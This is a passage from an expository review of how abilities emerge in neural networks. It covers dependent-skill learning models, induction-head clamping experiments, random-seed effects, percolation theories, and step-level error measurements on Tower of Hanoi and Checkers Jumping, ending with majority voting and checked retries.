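The quantization model assumes abrupt learning without explaining it. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived it for a simplified network trained on the same kind of parity problems. In their model, the strength of a skill is the product of two adjustable numbers, which stand for two layers of a network. While both are tiny, changing either one has little effect. As one grows, it speeds up the growth of the other, until the skill approaches full strength. As a fraction of its full value, the strength of skill $k$ after training time $T$ is

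$$\frac{1}{1+A\,e^{-c\,p_kT}},$$

where $p_k$ is how often the skill occurs, $c$ depends on the learning rate, and $A$ is larger the weaker the skill is at the start.

If a skill starts at a thousandth of its full strength, it grows from 10% to 90% of full strength while training time increases by a factor of 1.9. If it starts at a millionth, the factor is 1.4. The factor doesn't depend on the skill's frequency $p_k$, so on a logarithmic axis a rare skill appears later than a common one but just as suddenly. Skills appear even more abruptly as the size of the simplified network increases, because the network either has room for a skill or doesn't.

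Nam and colleagues fitted one constant to a network trained on a single parity problem. They then predicted when an ordinary two-layer network would learn each of five parity problems as training time, data or model size increased, and the predictions matched the network's behavior well. For training time, they got an equivalent result with a transformer, the architecture behind language models. The theory thus offers a mechanism for steep steps, but it assumes that each input uses exactly one skill, so it doesn't cover tasks that need several at once.

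### When one skill depends on another

Skills may also interfere with or build on each other. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a network on two independent parity problems, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer one took only about twice as long to learn, and most of its progress came right after the network had finished learning the common one. In a simplified model, they traced this to the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes. With plain gradient descent, the rare skill's learning time grew roughly in proportion to its rarity. With a rule that uses only the direction of each change, the common skill dominated the updates until the network had learned it, and the network then learned the rare one quickly. A forecaster who knows only how often a skill occurs could therefore be badly wrong about when a model will learn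 it.

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) object that the quantization model usually treats skills as independent. The open language models they studied mostly learned combined tasks after learning the component tasks.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) revises the model to include such dependence. In its version, the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to the skill's difficulty, given what the network has already learned, and inversely proportional to how often examples require it. For instance, computing $x^8$ directly may be hard, but a network that has learned to square a number can do it by squaring three times. Some skills also have strict prerequisites, so a network may have to learn a rarer skill before a more common one.

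They tested this on tasks that each combined a parity of their own with a shared parity. The answer was 0 if both parities were 1, and 1 otherwise. On one task that they traced, the loss levelled off near half a bit once the network had learned the task's own parity, then fell to nearly zero once it had learned the shared one. The task's own parity is 0 half the time, which settles the answer. The rest of the time, the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1 until the network learns the shared parity, so the loss averages half a bit.

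The first drop in loss would not have shown up in accuracy. A network that always answers 1 is right 75% of the time. A network that has learned only the first parity is right on half the inputs and guesses on the rest, so it is also right 75% of the time. Progress on one of two required skills can therefore clearly lower the loss without raising accuracy.

The training data also affected which skills were prerequisites. Networks learned the building blocks first when combined tasks were only slightly more common than their building blocks, but learned most of the combined tasks first when these were five times as common, which suggests a direct shortcut. Minniti and colleagues have not tested the theory on natural language, and they say it is unclear how far it extends to complex skills that develop gradually.

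### Combinations that improve gradually

A model may have every skill a task needs and still fail to use them together. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) assumes that each passage of text requires a random set of skills, and that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands the passage. Competence at a skill is the model's success rate on questions about passages that need it, so it can take any value from 0 to 1. Competence at a pair of skills is the success rate on questions about passages that need both.

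Their argument starts from excess loss, the part of a model's loss that does not come from the inherent unpredictability of text. They assume that errors on the questions closely track excess loss. In a widely used scaling law, ten times the parameters and ten times the data roughly halve it. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of passages. Then up to 20% of random pairs of passages contain a mistake. After the scale-up, the model makes mistakes on 5% of passages, so at most 10% of pairs contain one. The guarantee that held for single skills now holds for pairs of skills, and another tenfold scale-up extends it to groups of four. These guarantees are lower bounds on ability, so real models could do better.

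"Tenfold" here means that parameters and data each grow tenfold. Training compute is roughly proportional to their product, so each tenfold step multiplies compute by about a hundred.

Errors compound here, so combining twice as many skills requires half the error rate. Arora and Goyal therefore describe "slow emergence", and their theory contains no sudden threshold. It also can't identify a weakest link, because if a passage needs five skills and the model is unreliable on only one, a mistake counts against all five.

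The theory does explain how a model could handle combinations of skills it has never seen. With 10,000 skills there are about 400 trillion possible groups of four, far more than any training text could cover, so a model that is competent at even a tenth of them must have generalized. The scaling law is an observed regularity, but the random sets of skills and the link between excess loss and wrong answers are assumptions.

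### A threshold in the links between skills

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* shows that similar ingredients can also produce a sharp threshold. In this theory, two skills become linked once the training text has combined them often enough and the model has the prerequisites of both. If skill A is linked to B and B to C, the model can also combine A with C. It succeeds at a task if chains of links connect all the skills the task needs.

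When skills have fewer than one link each on average, they form only small, separate clusters. Above one link, a single large cluster appears. For a large number of skills with $d$ random links each on average, the share $\gamma$ of skills in that cluster satisfies

$$\gamma = 1-e^{-d\gamma}.$$

A task that needs $m$ skills then succeeds with probability at least $\gamma^m$:

| Average links per skill | Skills in the large cluster | Lower bound on success, five skills |
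|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% |
| 4 | 98% | 90% |

Success rises fairly gradually in this table, but it looks like a step against model size because, in the theory, the chance of a link rises very quickly as models grow. The formula $\gamma^m$ is the product rule with equal steps, so no single skill has to be the hardest. All the skills depend on the cluster forming. Advanced skills appear later because their prerequisites must first be in a large cluster of their own.

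The theory reproduces the known rule that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Its curves for sudden abilities use illustrative parameters and do not fit any particular task. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, two of whom had developed the theory, later found that it sometimes predicted higher accuracy when the ratio of data to parameters moved away from the best value, contrary to observation. Their revised version drops the condition that skills must occur together in the training text. Instead, a model acquires a skill by learning enough of the concepts behind it, and the large cluster still determines which skills it can combine.

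### Reasoning as a search for the next skill

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues built the revised graph into a theory of how models reason, which they call directed stochastic skill search. A model works through a task by moving from skill to skill. At each step it has some chance $r$ of choosing the next skill it needs and applying it correctly. A failed step uses up part of the budget but doesn't undo earlier progress. The chance of getting past one skill within $t$ tries is therefore

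$$1-(1-r)^t.$$

A skill that works on 1% of single tries has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries. If $r$ follows the logistic curve used earlier, allowing 100 tries has the mirror-image effect of requiring 100 equal steps: it moves the midpoint $4.97/a$ towards smaller scales and narrows the transition from $4.39/a$ to $3.10/a$. At $a = 2$, a model could reach 50% success with about 1/300 of the training compute. Longer reasoning can therefore make an ability appear in smaller models, and somewhat more suddenly, by allowing more tries.

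That result depends on each try having a fresh chance of success and on the model detecting when it has failed. A model that repeats the same mistake gains nothing from more tries. The limit on steps can also be a bottleneck, because a task that needs 50 skills in a row can't be completed in 40 steps, however good the model is at each skill.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues compared their theory with published results for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME, an American mathematics competition. With parameters chosen as plausible for these models, accuracy in the theory rose roughly with the logarithm of compute, as the published scores did. Those scores are averages over many problems, so they could rise smoothly whether or not individual problems have thresholds.

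### How averages hide thresholds

A benchmark score is the average of a model's success rates on individual tasks. In the skill-search theory, the score improves smoothly if the tasks vary widely and continuously in difficulty, but can improve in steps if they cluster at similar difficulties.

Suppose three benchmarks have 100 tasks each, and a model's success on each task jumps from 0% to 100% at some threshold of training compute. In the first benchmark, the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between $10^{22}$ and $10^{26}$ operations. In the second, half are close to $10^{23.5}$ and half are close to $10^{25.5}$. In the third, all are close to $10^{24.5}$.

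| Training compute | Spread evenly | Two clusters | One cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $10^{23}$ | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| $10^{24}$ | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| $10^{25}$ | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| $10^{26}$ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first benchmark gains a steady 25 points for each tenfold increase in compute, even though performance on each of its tasks jumps. Extrapolating that line from $10^{24}$ would predict the next score correctly, but not which tasks the next model will solve, since each unsolved task has an even chance of being among them. The first two benchmarks have the same score at $10^{24}$, yet the next tenfold increase adds 25 points to one and nothing to the other. Performance on a single task that needs every skill jumps instead of rising steadily.

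Experiments confirm that averages can hide abrupt learning. When Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 independent parity tasks, the transition in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the median task's transition. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for the same pattern in real text, using more than 110 training runs with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens. The loss on an individual token typically stayed level, dropped within a limited stretch of training, and then leveled off again. Many of these drops came early in training, and progressively fewer came later. They could closely reconstruct how fast the average loss fell as training time, data or model size increased, using the distribution of drop times and one typical shape for the drop.

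Wang and colleagues also made a model's loss fall 11% faster by giving more weight to text whose tokens the model was due to learn in a given stretch of training.

In the examples Wang and colleagues show from three separate runs, the drop for a given token came at a similar time in each run. This is some evidence that sudden drops aren't just noise. In Zhao and colleagues' small models, by contrast, the random starting point decided whether some abilities appeared at all. Wang and colleagues fitted a single S-curve to each token, which picks out its largest drop and can miss smaller ones, so their results don't settle whether most tokens depend on one skill or several. They also measured the prediction of single tokens, so they didn't test whether a model can do a task with many required steps only once it learns the last missing skill.

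## Training experiments that isolate the parts of an ability

Researchers who train a small network on an artificial task can know which parts make up an ability. They can supply some of those parts ready-made while the network learns the rest, which tests whether a missing part delays the whole ability.

### A network that learns to match and copy

The most detailed experiment of this kind concerns the *induction head*, a component of transformers that continues a pattern from earlier in a sequence. Given the sequence A 0 B 1 A, an induction head finds the earlier A, looks up what followed it, and predicts 0. Language models may rely on induction heads to learn from examples in their input. These heads tend to form around when the loss suddenly drops during training.

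A transformer moves information between positions in a sequence with *attention heads*. Each head has an attention pattern, a set of weights that determines how much it takes from each earlier position. An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies each item one position forward, so that the position holding the label 0 also records that A came just before it. The induction head then attends to a position whose record matches the current item, A, and copies the label at that position to the output.

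Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer on a task that requires copying a label from earlier in the sequence. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again, which the network had to label. There were 50 characters and five labels, and the researchers reassigned the labels at random in every sequence so that the network could not memorize which label belonged to which character.

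Guessing among five labels gives 20% accuracy. The network reached about 50% and stayed there for a long time, because it had learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence but not which of them was correct. Accuracy then rose suddenly to 99.99%. The trained network also worked on characters and pairs of labels it had never seen, so it had learned a general method.

Several second-layer heads learned the same function. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about a percentage point, since the others could compensate. Networks with a single working head in the second layer also learned the task, though later. The task therefore requires matching and copying, but no particular head has to do them.

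### Supplying one part at a time

Singh and colleagues then used a method they call *clamping*. From the start of training, they fixed one part of the computation at its correct values and let the network learn everything else. For these tests they kept only the strongest second-layer head.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
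| Attention to the previous item | Everything else | Much the same as with nothing supplied |
| All of layer 1 | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Layer 1 and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| Layer 1 and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| Layer 1 and matching | Copying | Smooth |

They concluded that three parts interact: the layer-1 computation, matching and copying. Earlier researchers had concentrated on matching and often assumed that copying was easy.

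Copying can be the part that delays the ability. When each part was learned with the other two supplied, adding characters slowed matching but not copying, and adding labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the whole ability in ordinary training, so which part delays it depends on the training data. The main results held across five random starting points, although in some of them networks with 15 labels learned as quickly as networks with 10.

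Clamping gives better evidence about cause than measuring the parts during an ordinary run. Singh and colleagues also tried the more usual approach. They took *checkpoints*, copies of the network saved during an ordinary run, replaced the matching part of each with a perfect one, and measured how well the network copied. Copying seemed to arrive suddenly. When they instead supplied perfect matching throughout training, copying improved smoothly from the start. In the ordinary run, better copying helps little while the network still attends to the wrong label. A component whose score jumps during training may therefore be easy to learn gradually once the components it depends on work.

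They also made the supplied head's matching less and less accurate. Learning first slowed and then went back to the usual plateau and drop. When the head always attended to the wrong label, however, learning was smooth again. The network copied both labels and subtracted the wrong one, which worked because there were only two labels, so consistently picking the wrong one also identified the right one.

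A ready-made part also has to fit the rest of the network. In a separate test, Singh and colleagues took the first layer of a fully trained network and trained a new second layer on top. The second layer learned much faster if both layers had started from the same set of random values. First layers from other trained networks worked equally well, but they stored the result in a form that the new second layer had to learn to use.

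### How smooth parts produce a sudden whole

To explain the jump, Singh and colleagues used a toy model with three vectors, $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$, one for each part. Training adjusts all three to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac12\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a_i^{*}b_j^{*}c_k^{*}-a_ib_jc_k\right)^2,$$

where the starred values are the correct ones. The mechanism is easiest to see if each vector is a single number with a correct value of 1. Gradient descent then changes $a$ at the rate

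$$\frac{da}{dt}=(1-abc)\,bc.$$

$a$ grows at a rate proportional to $bc$, so none of the three numbers grows much until the others have grown. The same is true of the two numbers in Nam and colleagues' model of a single skill.

The table gives the time at which the product $abc$ reaches 10% and 90% of its correct value when every part that has to be learned starts at 0.01:

| Parts left to learn | Time to 10% | Time to 90% |
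|---|---|---|
| One, with two supplied | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Two, with one supplied | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Three | 98 | 100 |

The rise takes about two units of time in every case. With three parts, the rise looks like a vertical step because it follows a wait of 98 units. If the parts start at 0.001 instead, that wait is about ten times longer.

The wait is long because the network starts near a *saddle point*, a flat place on the loss surface from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. With two parts, a small move of size $\varepsilon$ in a good direction lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. With three parts, the reduction is proportional to $\varepsilon^3$, which is far smaller, so the plateau is harder to leave when there are more parts.

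This differs from the minimum rule, under which perfecting any step except the hardest does not change the limit. In the toy model, the three parts can be equally hard, and supplying any one of them helps the other two develop sooner, in this case cutting the wait from 98 units to 3.5. A plateau followed by a jump therefore does not by itself show that one step was harder than the rest.

### Combining shape, size and color

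In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied a looser kind of combination than the induction-head task, which has one correct procedure with fixed parts. They trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to draw circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training data covered four of the eight combinations. Of the other four, three differed from some training combination in only one property, and the small blue triangle differed from every training combination in at least two.

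Separate classifiers judged the shape, size and color of each generated image, and the score was the product of the probabilities that each was correct. When asked for a small blue triangle, the model got the shape and size roughly right by the fourth pass through the data, but kept drawing it in red, the most common color in training. It began to draw new combinations closer to the training examples in blue around the 20th pass, and the small blue triangle around the 40th. The average of the three probabilities improved gradually, while their product stayed low and then rose suddenly.

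Part of that result follows from the scoring. If shape and size are perfect and color is always wrong, the average is 67% and the product is zero, whatever the model has learned internally. The late arrival of color, however, is an experimental finding, and it makes color the weakest-link step for this combination. The timing also shows that testing steps separately can mislead. The model could draw some other new shapes in blue about 20 passes before it could draw a small blue triangle, so someone who had tested blue on those shapes would have expected the small blue triangle too early.

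Okawa and colleagues illustrated their idea with a model based on coin flips. A network has a chance $p$ of acquiring each of $n$ abilities at every time step, and never loses one. The chance that it has all of them after $t$ steps is

$$P=\left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n.$$

With $p=0.1$, the chance reaches 50% after 7 steps for one ability, 26 steps for ten, and 48 steps for a hundred. This calculation assumes that every ability is learned at the same rate, so it doesn't describe an experiment in which color lagged behind. Requiring more abilities also doesn't shorten the rise from 10% to 90%, which takes about 21 steps with one ability and 28 with ten. The ten-ability curve looks sharper because it is nearly flat at first, and its rise is much narrower on a logarithmic time axis.

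The researchers repeated the test with photographs of faces, combining gender, smile and hair color. The model again tended to learn new combinations later the further they were from the training data, though it learned one of them before it had mastered the combinations it was trained on.

### Whether components come before combinations

Nobody knows the full list of parts that make up a language model's abilities, but researchers can build tasks out of simpler ones and check which the model learns first. Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with 53 simple tasks and 38 combined ones, using checkpoints of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. One combined task was to turn "write" into "WRITING", which requires changing the word to its "-ing" form and capitalizing it. The researchers counted a task as learned once accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

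In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the combined task no earlier than its components. In 19 they learned it before one component, and in three before both. All three involved giving a word's first letter. Models learned the tasks in a similar order, even when trained on different data, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. This agreement dropped substantially when the researchers defined learning relative to each model's own best score.

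The product rule predicts the usual order. If a model succeeds at each of two components 80% of the time, it should succeed at their combination 64% of the time, so the combination passes an 80% threshold later even if combining them adds no difficulty. The 22 exceptions are more informative, because a model that can do the combined task without passing the test of a component either has another way of doing the task or does the component worse by itself than as part of the task.

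Another result suggests that combining the parts can itself be difficult. Liu and colleagues used the training curves of other tasks that produced similar activity inside the model to predict how accuracy on a combined task would change during training. When they used only simple tasks, the average prediction error rose for every model, by a mean of 13.5 percentage points.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) shows that a network can learn a required step without any visible change in the overall loss. The researchers trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers and grouped the digits whose loss fell at the same time. Ordinary loss curves separated the hundreds from the tens, for instance, but did not pick out the digits that needed a carry. The researchers then divided each change in loss among different directions in which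 training had moved the parameters, and grouped the digits again along each direction. One group now consisted almost entirely of digits with a carry, and many groups had sudden drops in loss while the overall loss was flat. The method also found groups with shared grammar in a model trained on Wikipedia. The researchers did not test whether networks learn components before combinations of them.

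The order of learning is not enough by itself to show that a missing component held back the combination. Minniti and colleagues, who found that the mix of training data can reverse the order, tried supplying the missing structure. They trained a transformer on 300 examples to write numbers in words, and it got only 62% right on new numbers with zeros inside them, such as 3002. They then wrote a program for the task, trained a second network organized like the program, and used that network's intermediate results as extra targets for the transformer. Accuracy on those numbers rose to 89%. This is good evidence that missing intermediate steps had limited the transformer, but the researchers supplied all the steps together, so they could not tell which mattered most.

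### Chance as a rival explanation

A jump may also come from luck. Training starts from random parameter values and presents the data in random order, and a number called the *seed* determines both.

Zhao and colleagues trained 250 small transformers at each of several sizes on a counting task, with the same data and settings but different random seeds. Some seeds gave steady improvement with size, and others gave a flat line followed by a jump. They also trained 200 networks per size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, one that mostly failed and one that did well. The most common result jumped at a certain size, but the share of successful runs and their average accuracy mostly rose gradually.

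This can mislead. Suppose, for example, that a successful run scores 90% and a failed one scores 5%, and that the chance of success is 20%, 50% and 80% at three increasing model sizes. The average score then rises steadily, from 22% to 48% to 73%. But someone who trains one model at each size has a 64% chance of seeing a single jump from 5% to 90%, and a 20% chance of seeing a larger model do worse than a smaller one.

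The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them. In their multiple-choice experiment, the 80 copies' general training losses formed a single smooth peak, but their losses on the exam questions fell into clusters. A developer watching only the training loss would not have known which copies could answer the questions.

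A network can also fail a test because it learned a different solution, rather than because it lacks a step. In another test, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order. On sentences where the rules differ, most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the simpler rule and applied it consistently. Three-layer networks clustered around 70% and applied neither rule reliably.

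The networks needed a minimum size to learn the ability, and above that size their chance of learning it grew, so chance explains only part of the results. One-layer networks were perfect on the lengths they had trained on but never managed to add 40-digit numbers, however wide they were. Successful runs first appeared at three layers when the researchers increased depth, and at two heads per layer when they increased width. Larger networks were needed before most runs succeeded.

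### Learning where to attend

Luck and hard steps are compatible explanations if luck decides when a network learns the hard step. Baherwani and colleagues looked for such a step in Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. One task was to continue a repeated string of numbers, the kind of matching and copying that induction heads do. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. In a given run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two saved checkpoints, which are mostly 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000.

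To find out what had changed, the researchers took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier checkpoint could already do most of the rest of the computation and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. One of the heads attended to the previous item and another to the item to be copied, much like the parts in Singh and colleagues' small network. No single head accounted for the effect, so the missing step was a change in several heads together.

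Inserting patterns into a saved checkpoint shows what would complete the ability then, but not how training would have gone if the patterns had been there from the beginning. Baherwani and colleagues tested that on artificial tasks where they knew the correct pattern. In one, a network read 16 bits and had to output 16 more, each the parity of three input bits. It learned the outputs one at a time, with a sudden drop in loss for each. When the researchers biased its attention towards the right bits from the start, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost immediately.

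The difficulty depended on how many patterns were possible. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, and 12,870 ways to choose eight. Networks had the most trouble with patterns that used about half the bits. With 32 bits, they learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps except the two simplest patterns, which used either a single bit or all of them. In a second task, each output depended on a small neighborhood in the previous row. Making the rows longer lengthened the plateau, even though the rule stayed the same. At 512 cells per row, the networks made no progress in 10,000 steps. When attention was biased towards the relevant cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps.

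These results suggest one reason size helps. Baherwani and colleagues found that adding attention heads improved learning on both artificial tasks. They think each head searches for the right pattern separately, so a model with more heads is more likely to find it. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), an essay that accompanies the paper, compares the heads to lottery tickets and describes scale as raising the probability that a model acquires an ability. It also notes that Pythia models of the same size reached similar training loss but differed greatly in what they could do.

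### From training time to model size

Singh et al. and Okawa et al. plotted success against training time, with network size fixed. Okawa et al. hypothesized that larger models gain abilities suddenly for the same reason. A sudden change during one training run does not establish that abilities also change suddenly from one model size to the next.

The two are linked if larger models learn the critical step earlier, because a model has the ability only if it learned that step before training ended. Suppose training lasts 143,000 training steps, as for Pythia, and the median time to learn the critical step halves from each model size to the next. Suppose also that learning times at each size follow a bell curve on a logarithmic axis, with about two-thirds of runs within a factor of two of the median.

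| Median time to learn the step | Share of runs that learn it before training ends |
|---|---|
| 400,000 steps | 7% |
| 200,000 steps | 31% |
| 100,000 steps | 70% |
| 50,000 steps | 94% |

Each run could change from failure to success almost instantly, yet the chance of success rises over several model sizes. If learning times varied much less between runs, that rise would happen within one or two sizes. The sharpness of the threshold in size depends on how much learning times vary between seeds and how quickly learning speeds up with size, and neither can be measured from a single training curve.

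Training for longer would also move the threshold towards smaller models in this example. More training could not help a network that lacks the capacity for the method, as one-layer networks seemed to in Zhao and colleagues' addition task. A developer who sees a small model fail therefore needs to know whether it would have succeeded with more training or another seed. Baherwani and colleagues' evidence that larger models learn earlier comes from simple tasks and models with at most 410 million parameters. They leave open whether the pattern extends to more sophisticated abilities.

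## Puzzle experiments that score every step

In some puzzles, the rules determine the correct result of every move, so a program can score each move separately and find the ones a model tends to get wrong. Researchers can therefore look for hard steps in large, finished models as well as in small networks trained for an experiment.

Denys Pushkin and Emmanuel Abbé made the clearest measurement of this kind in *LEAD*, which compares two such puzzles. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues had used both puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) to test reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Those models usually solved Tower of Hanoi with up to five or six disks but almost never with more, and giving them the solution strategy helped little.

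### Two puzzles with known moves

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and $n$ disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The other $n-1$ disks have to move to the spare peg before the largest disk can move, and then move again to go on top of it. The minimum number of moves $M(n)$ is therefore $2M(n-1)+1$, which equals $2^n-1$. Twelve disks need 4,095 moves and 20 disks need 1,048,575.

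Checkers Jumping uses a row of $2n+1$ cells, with $n$ red checkers on the left, $n$ blue ones on the right and an empty cell between them. The player has to swap the two colors. Red checkers move only to the right and blue ones only to the left, by sliding into the empty cell or by jumping into it over one checker of the other color. Every red checker has to pass every blue one, which takes $n^2$ jumps, and $2n$ slides cover the remaining distance. The total is $n^2+2n = (n+1)^2-1$ moves, or 195 with 13 checkers of each color.

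Pushkin and Abbé put the optimal strategy in the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. It had to write down each move and the resulting position without using tools. Being able to write and run a short program would make the task much easier, so these tests measure how reliably a model follows a long procedure by itself.

The researchers compared three ways of running the puzzles. In the first, the model wrote the whole solution in one response. In the second, it wrote as much as it could, then continued from the latest position in a new response. In the third, it made one move per call and saw only the instructions and the current position. All the models got much further with one move per call. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 did so even though they ran at low reasoning effort in that setting and at high effort when writing the whole solution at once. But a model that sees only the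 current position can't go back and correct an earlier move.

### Where the errors fall

Pushkin and Abbé had o4-mini attempt every Hanoi move 25 times and every Checkers Jumping move 50 times to estimate the error rate of each move. In Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the model got no move wrong more than twice in 25 attempts (8%). Even the double failures may be due to chance, because if all 4,095 moves in the 12-disk puzzle had a true error rate of 0.5%, about 28 of them would still fail at least twice.

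In Checkers Jumping, o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers of each color, it failed some moves more than half the time. GPT-5.2's error rate had similar peaks with 15 of each color. Failures this frequent can't be chance errors on moves that the model nearly always gets right. The 168-move Checkers Jumping puzzle thus had clear weakest-link steps, while the test detected none in the 4,095-move puzzle.

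In Checkers Jumping, errors came mostly from writing out the new board rather than choosing the move. The researchers had o4-mini answer 32 times at each move and used the most common answer. It then did about as well when it had to choose the move and write out the new board as when they gave it the move and it only had to write out the board. With 13 checkers of each color, o4-mini's typical error on its hardest moves was to drop one red checker from a long run of reds. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue checker to a long run of blues. After either error, the next call started from a board with the wrong number of cells.

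In Hanoi each disk has its own number, so the model never has to copy a long run of identical symbols, and most of its errors came from choosing the wrong move. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers or the cells would prevent many of the copying errors, but they left that test for later. If they are right, these moves are hard because of the notation rather than the puzzle's rules.

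A test that scores only whole solutions would miss the difference between the two puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on both puzzles and seven others, and accepted only completely valid solutions. They report that success often fell by more than 50% beyond some level of complexity. They interpret an abrupt fall as a sign that a model relies on brittle shortcuts, because they expect real step-by-step reasoning to degrade gradually.

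Their own formula for Hanoi undermines that reading. In it, every move succeeds with the same probability $p$, so a solution for $n$ disks succeeds with probability $p^{2^n-1}$. With $p$ at 99.9%, success falls from 77% with eight disks to 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. A model that applied the right procedure with a small, constant error rate would therefore also collapse, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

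### What voting does to a hard step

One remedy for an unreliable step is to ask the model several times and take the most common answer. Suppose only two answers are possible, the model gives the right one with probability $p$, and its tries are independent. Out of $N$ votes, the right answer gets $Np$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$, and it wins if it gets more than $N/2$. The distance between $Np$ and $N/2$ grows in proportion to $N$, while the standard deviation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt N$. With enough votes, the model is therefore almost certain to choose the right answer if $p$ is above 50% and the wrong one if $p$ is below 50%.

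For example, a model that gets a step right 60% of the time will cast an average of 60.6 correct votes out of 101, with a standard deviation of 4.9. The correct answer needs 51 votes to win, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so voting makes the step about 98% reliable. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers the step's reliability to about 2%.

The table compares this with accepting the first answer to lead by three votes, as Meyerson and colleagues did, and with retrying until a perfect checker accepts an answer.

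| Right on a single try | First to lead by 3 votes | Majority of 101 votes | Up to 100 checked tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01% | about 0% | 99.4% |
| 40% | 23% | 2% | about 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | about 100% |
| 60% | 77% | 98% | about 100% |
| 90% | 99.9% | about 100% | about 100% |

*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result and compares it to the threshold theorems for building reliable computers from unreliable parts. If the model gets a step right with probability $p$, the number of votes needed for a given reliability grows as $1/(p-\tfrac12)^2$. A step the model gets right 51% of the time therefore needs about 100 times as many votes as one it gets right 60% of the time.

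Voting can thus turn gradual improvement at a hard step into sudden improvement on the whole task. Suppose success at the step follows a logistic curve with a steepness of 2. Going from 40% to 60% then takes about 2.5 times the compute. If the task has only that one hard step, a system that takes 101 votes at each step would go from 2% to 98% success on the whole task over the same range of compute. Its transition is about eight times narrower than it would be without voting.

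The 50% threshold applies when all the wrong votes go to the same answer. If the model gives several different wrong answers, the right one only has to be more common than any one of them. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over six wrong answers, so that it gives each wrong answer 10% of the time. With 101 votes, it will almost always choose the right answer.

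*From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) calculates how the distribution of wrong answers can affect voting with 16 votes. In its example, a model is right 30% of the time, wrong 60% of the time, and gives no usable answer the remaining 10%. Voting succeeds 7.4% of the time if all the wrong answers are the same, and 88.7% of the time if they are spread evenly over 32 different answers.

Li and Li also found a way to make a model's errors vary more between tries. On a word-sorting task, they shuffled the input between calls to a small Qwen model from Alibaba. Its accuracy on single tries hardly changed, but its accuracy after voting rose by 21.1 percentage points. A model may repeat a mistake because of how a question is written, and rewriting the question can prevent that.

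### Retries with a checker

If something can recognize a correct answer, the model needs to produce it only once. A step that works 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of succeeding within 100 independent tries, by the skill-search theory's formula $1-(1-p)^t$, and takes 20 tries on average. Voting would almost never get that step right. Any $p$ above zero is enough with enough tries, so there is no threshold at 50%.

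Li and Li show how much the two methods can differ, using published answers from Meta's Llama-3-70B to a set of competition mathematics problems. With 16 answers per problem, at least one was right on 80.0% of the problems, so a perfect checker would have solved that many. With 1,024 answers, the figure rose to 95.2%. Voting for the most common answer solved only about 60% of the problems throughout.

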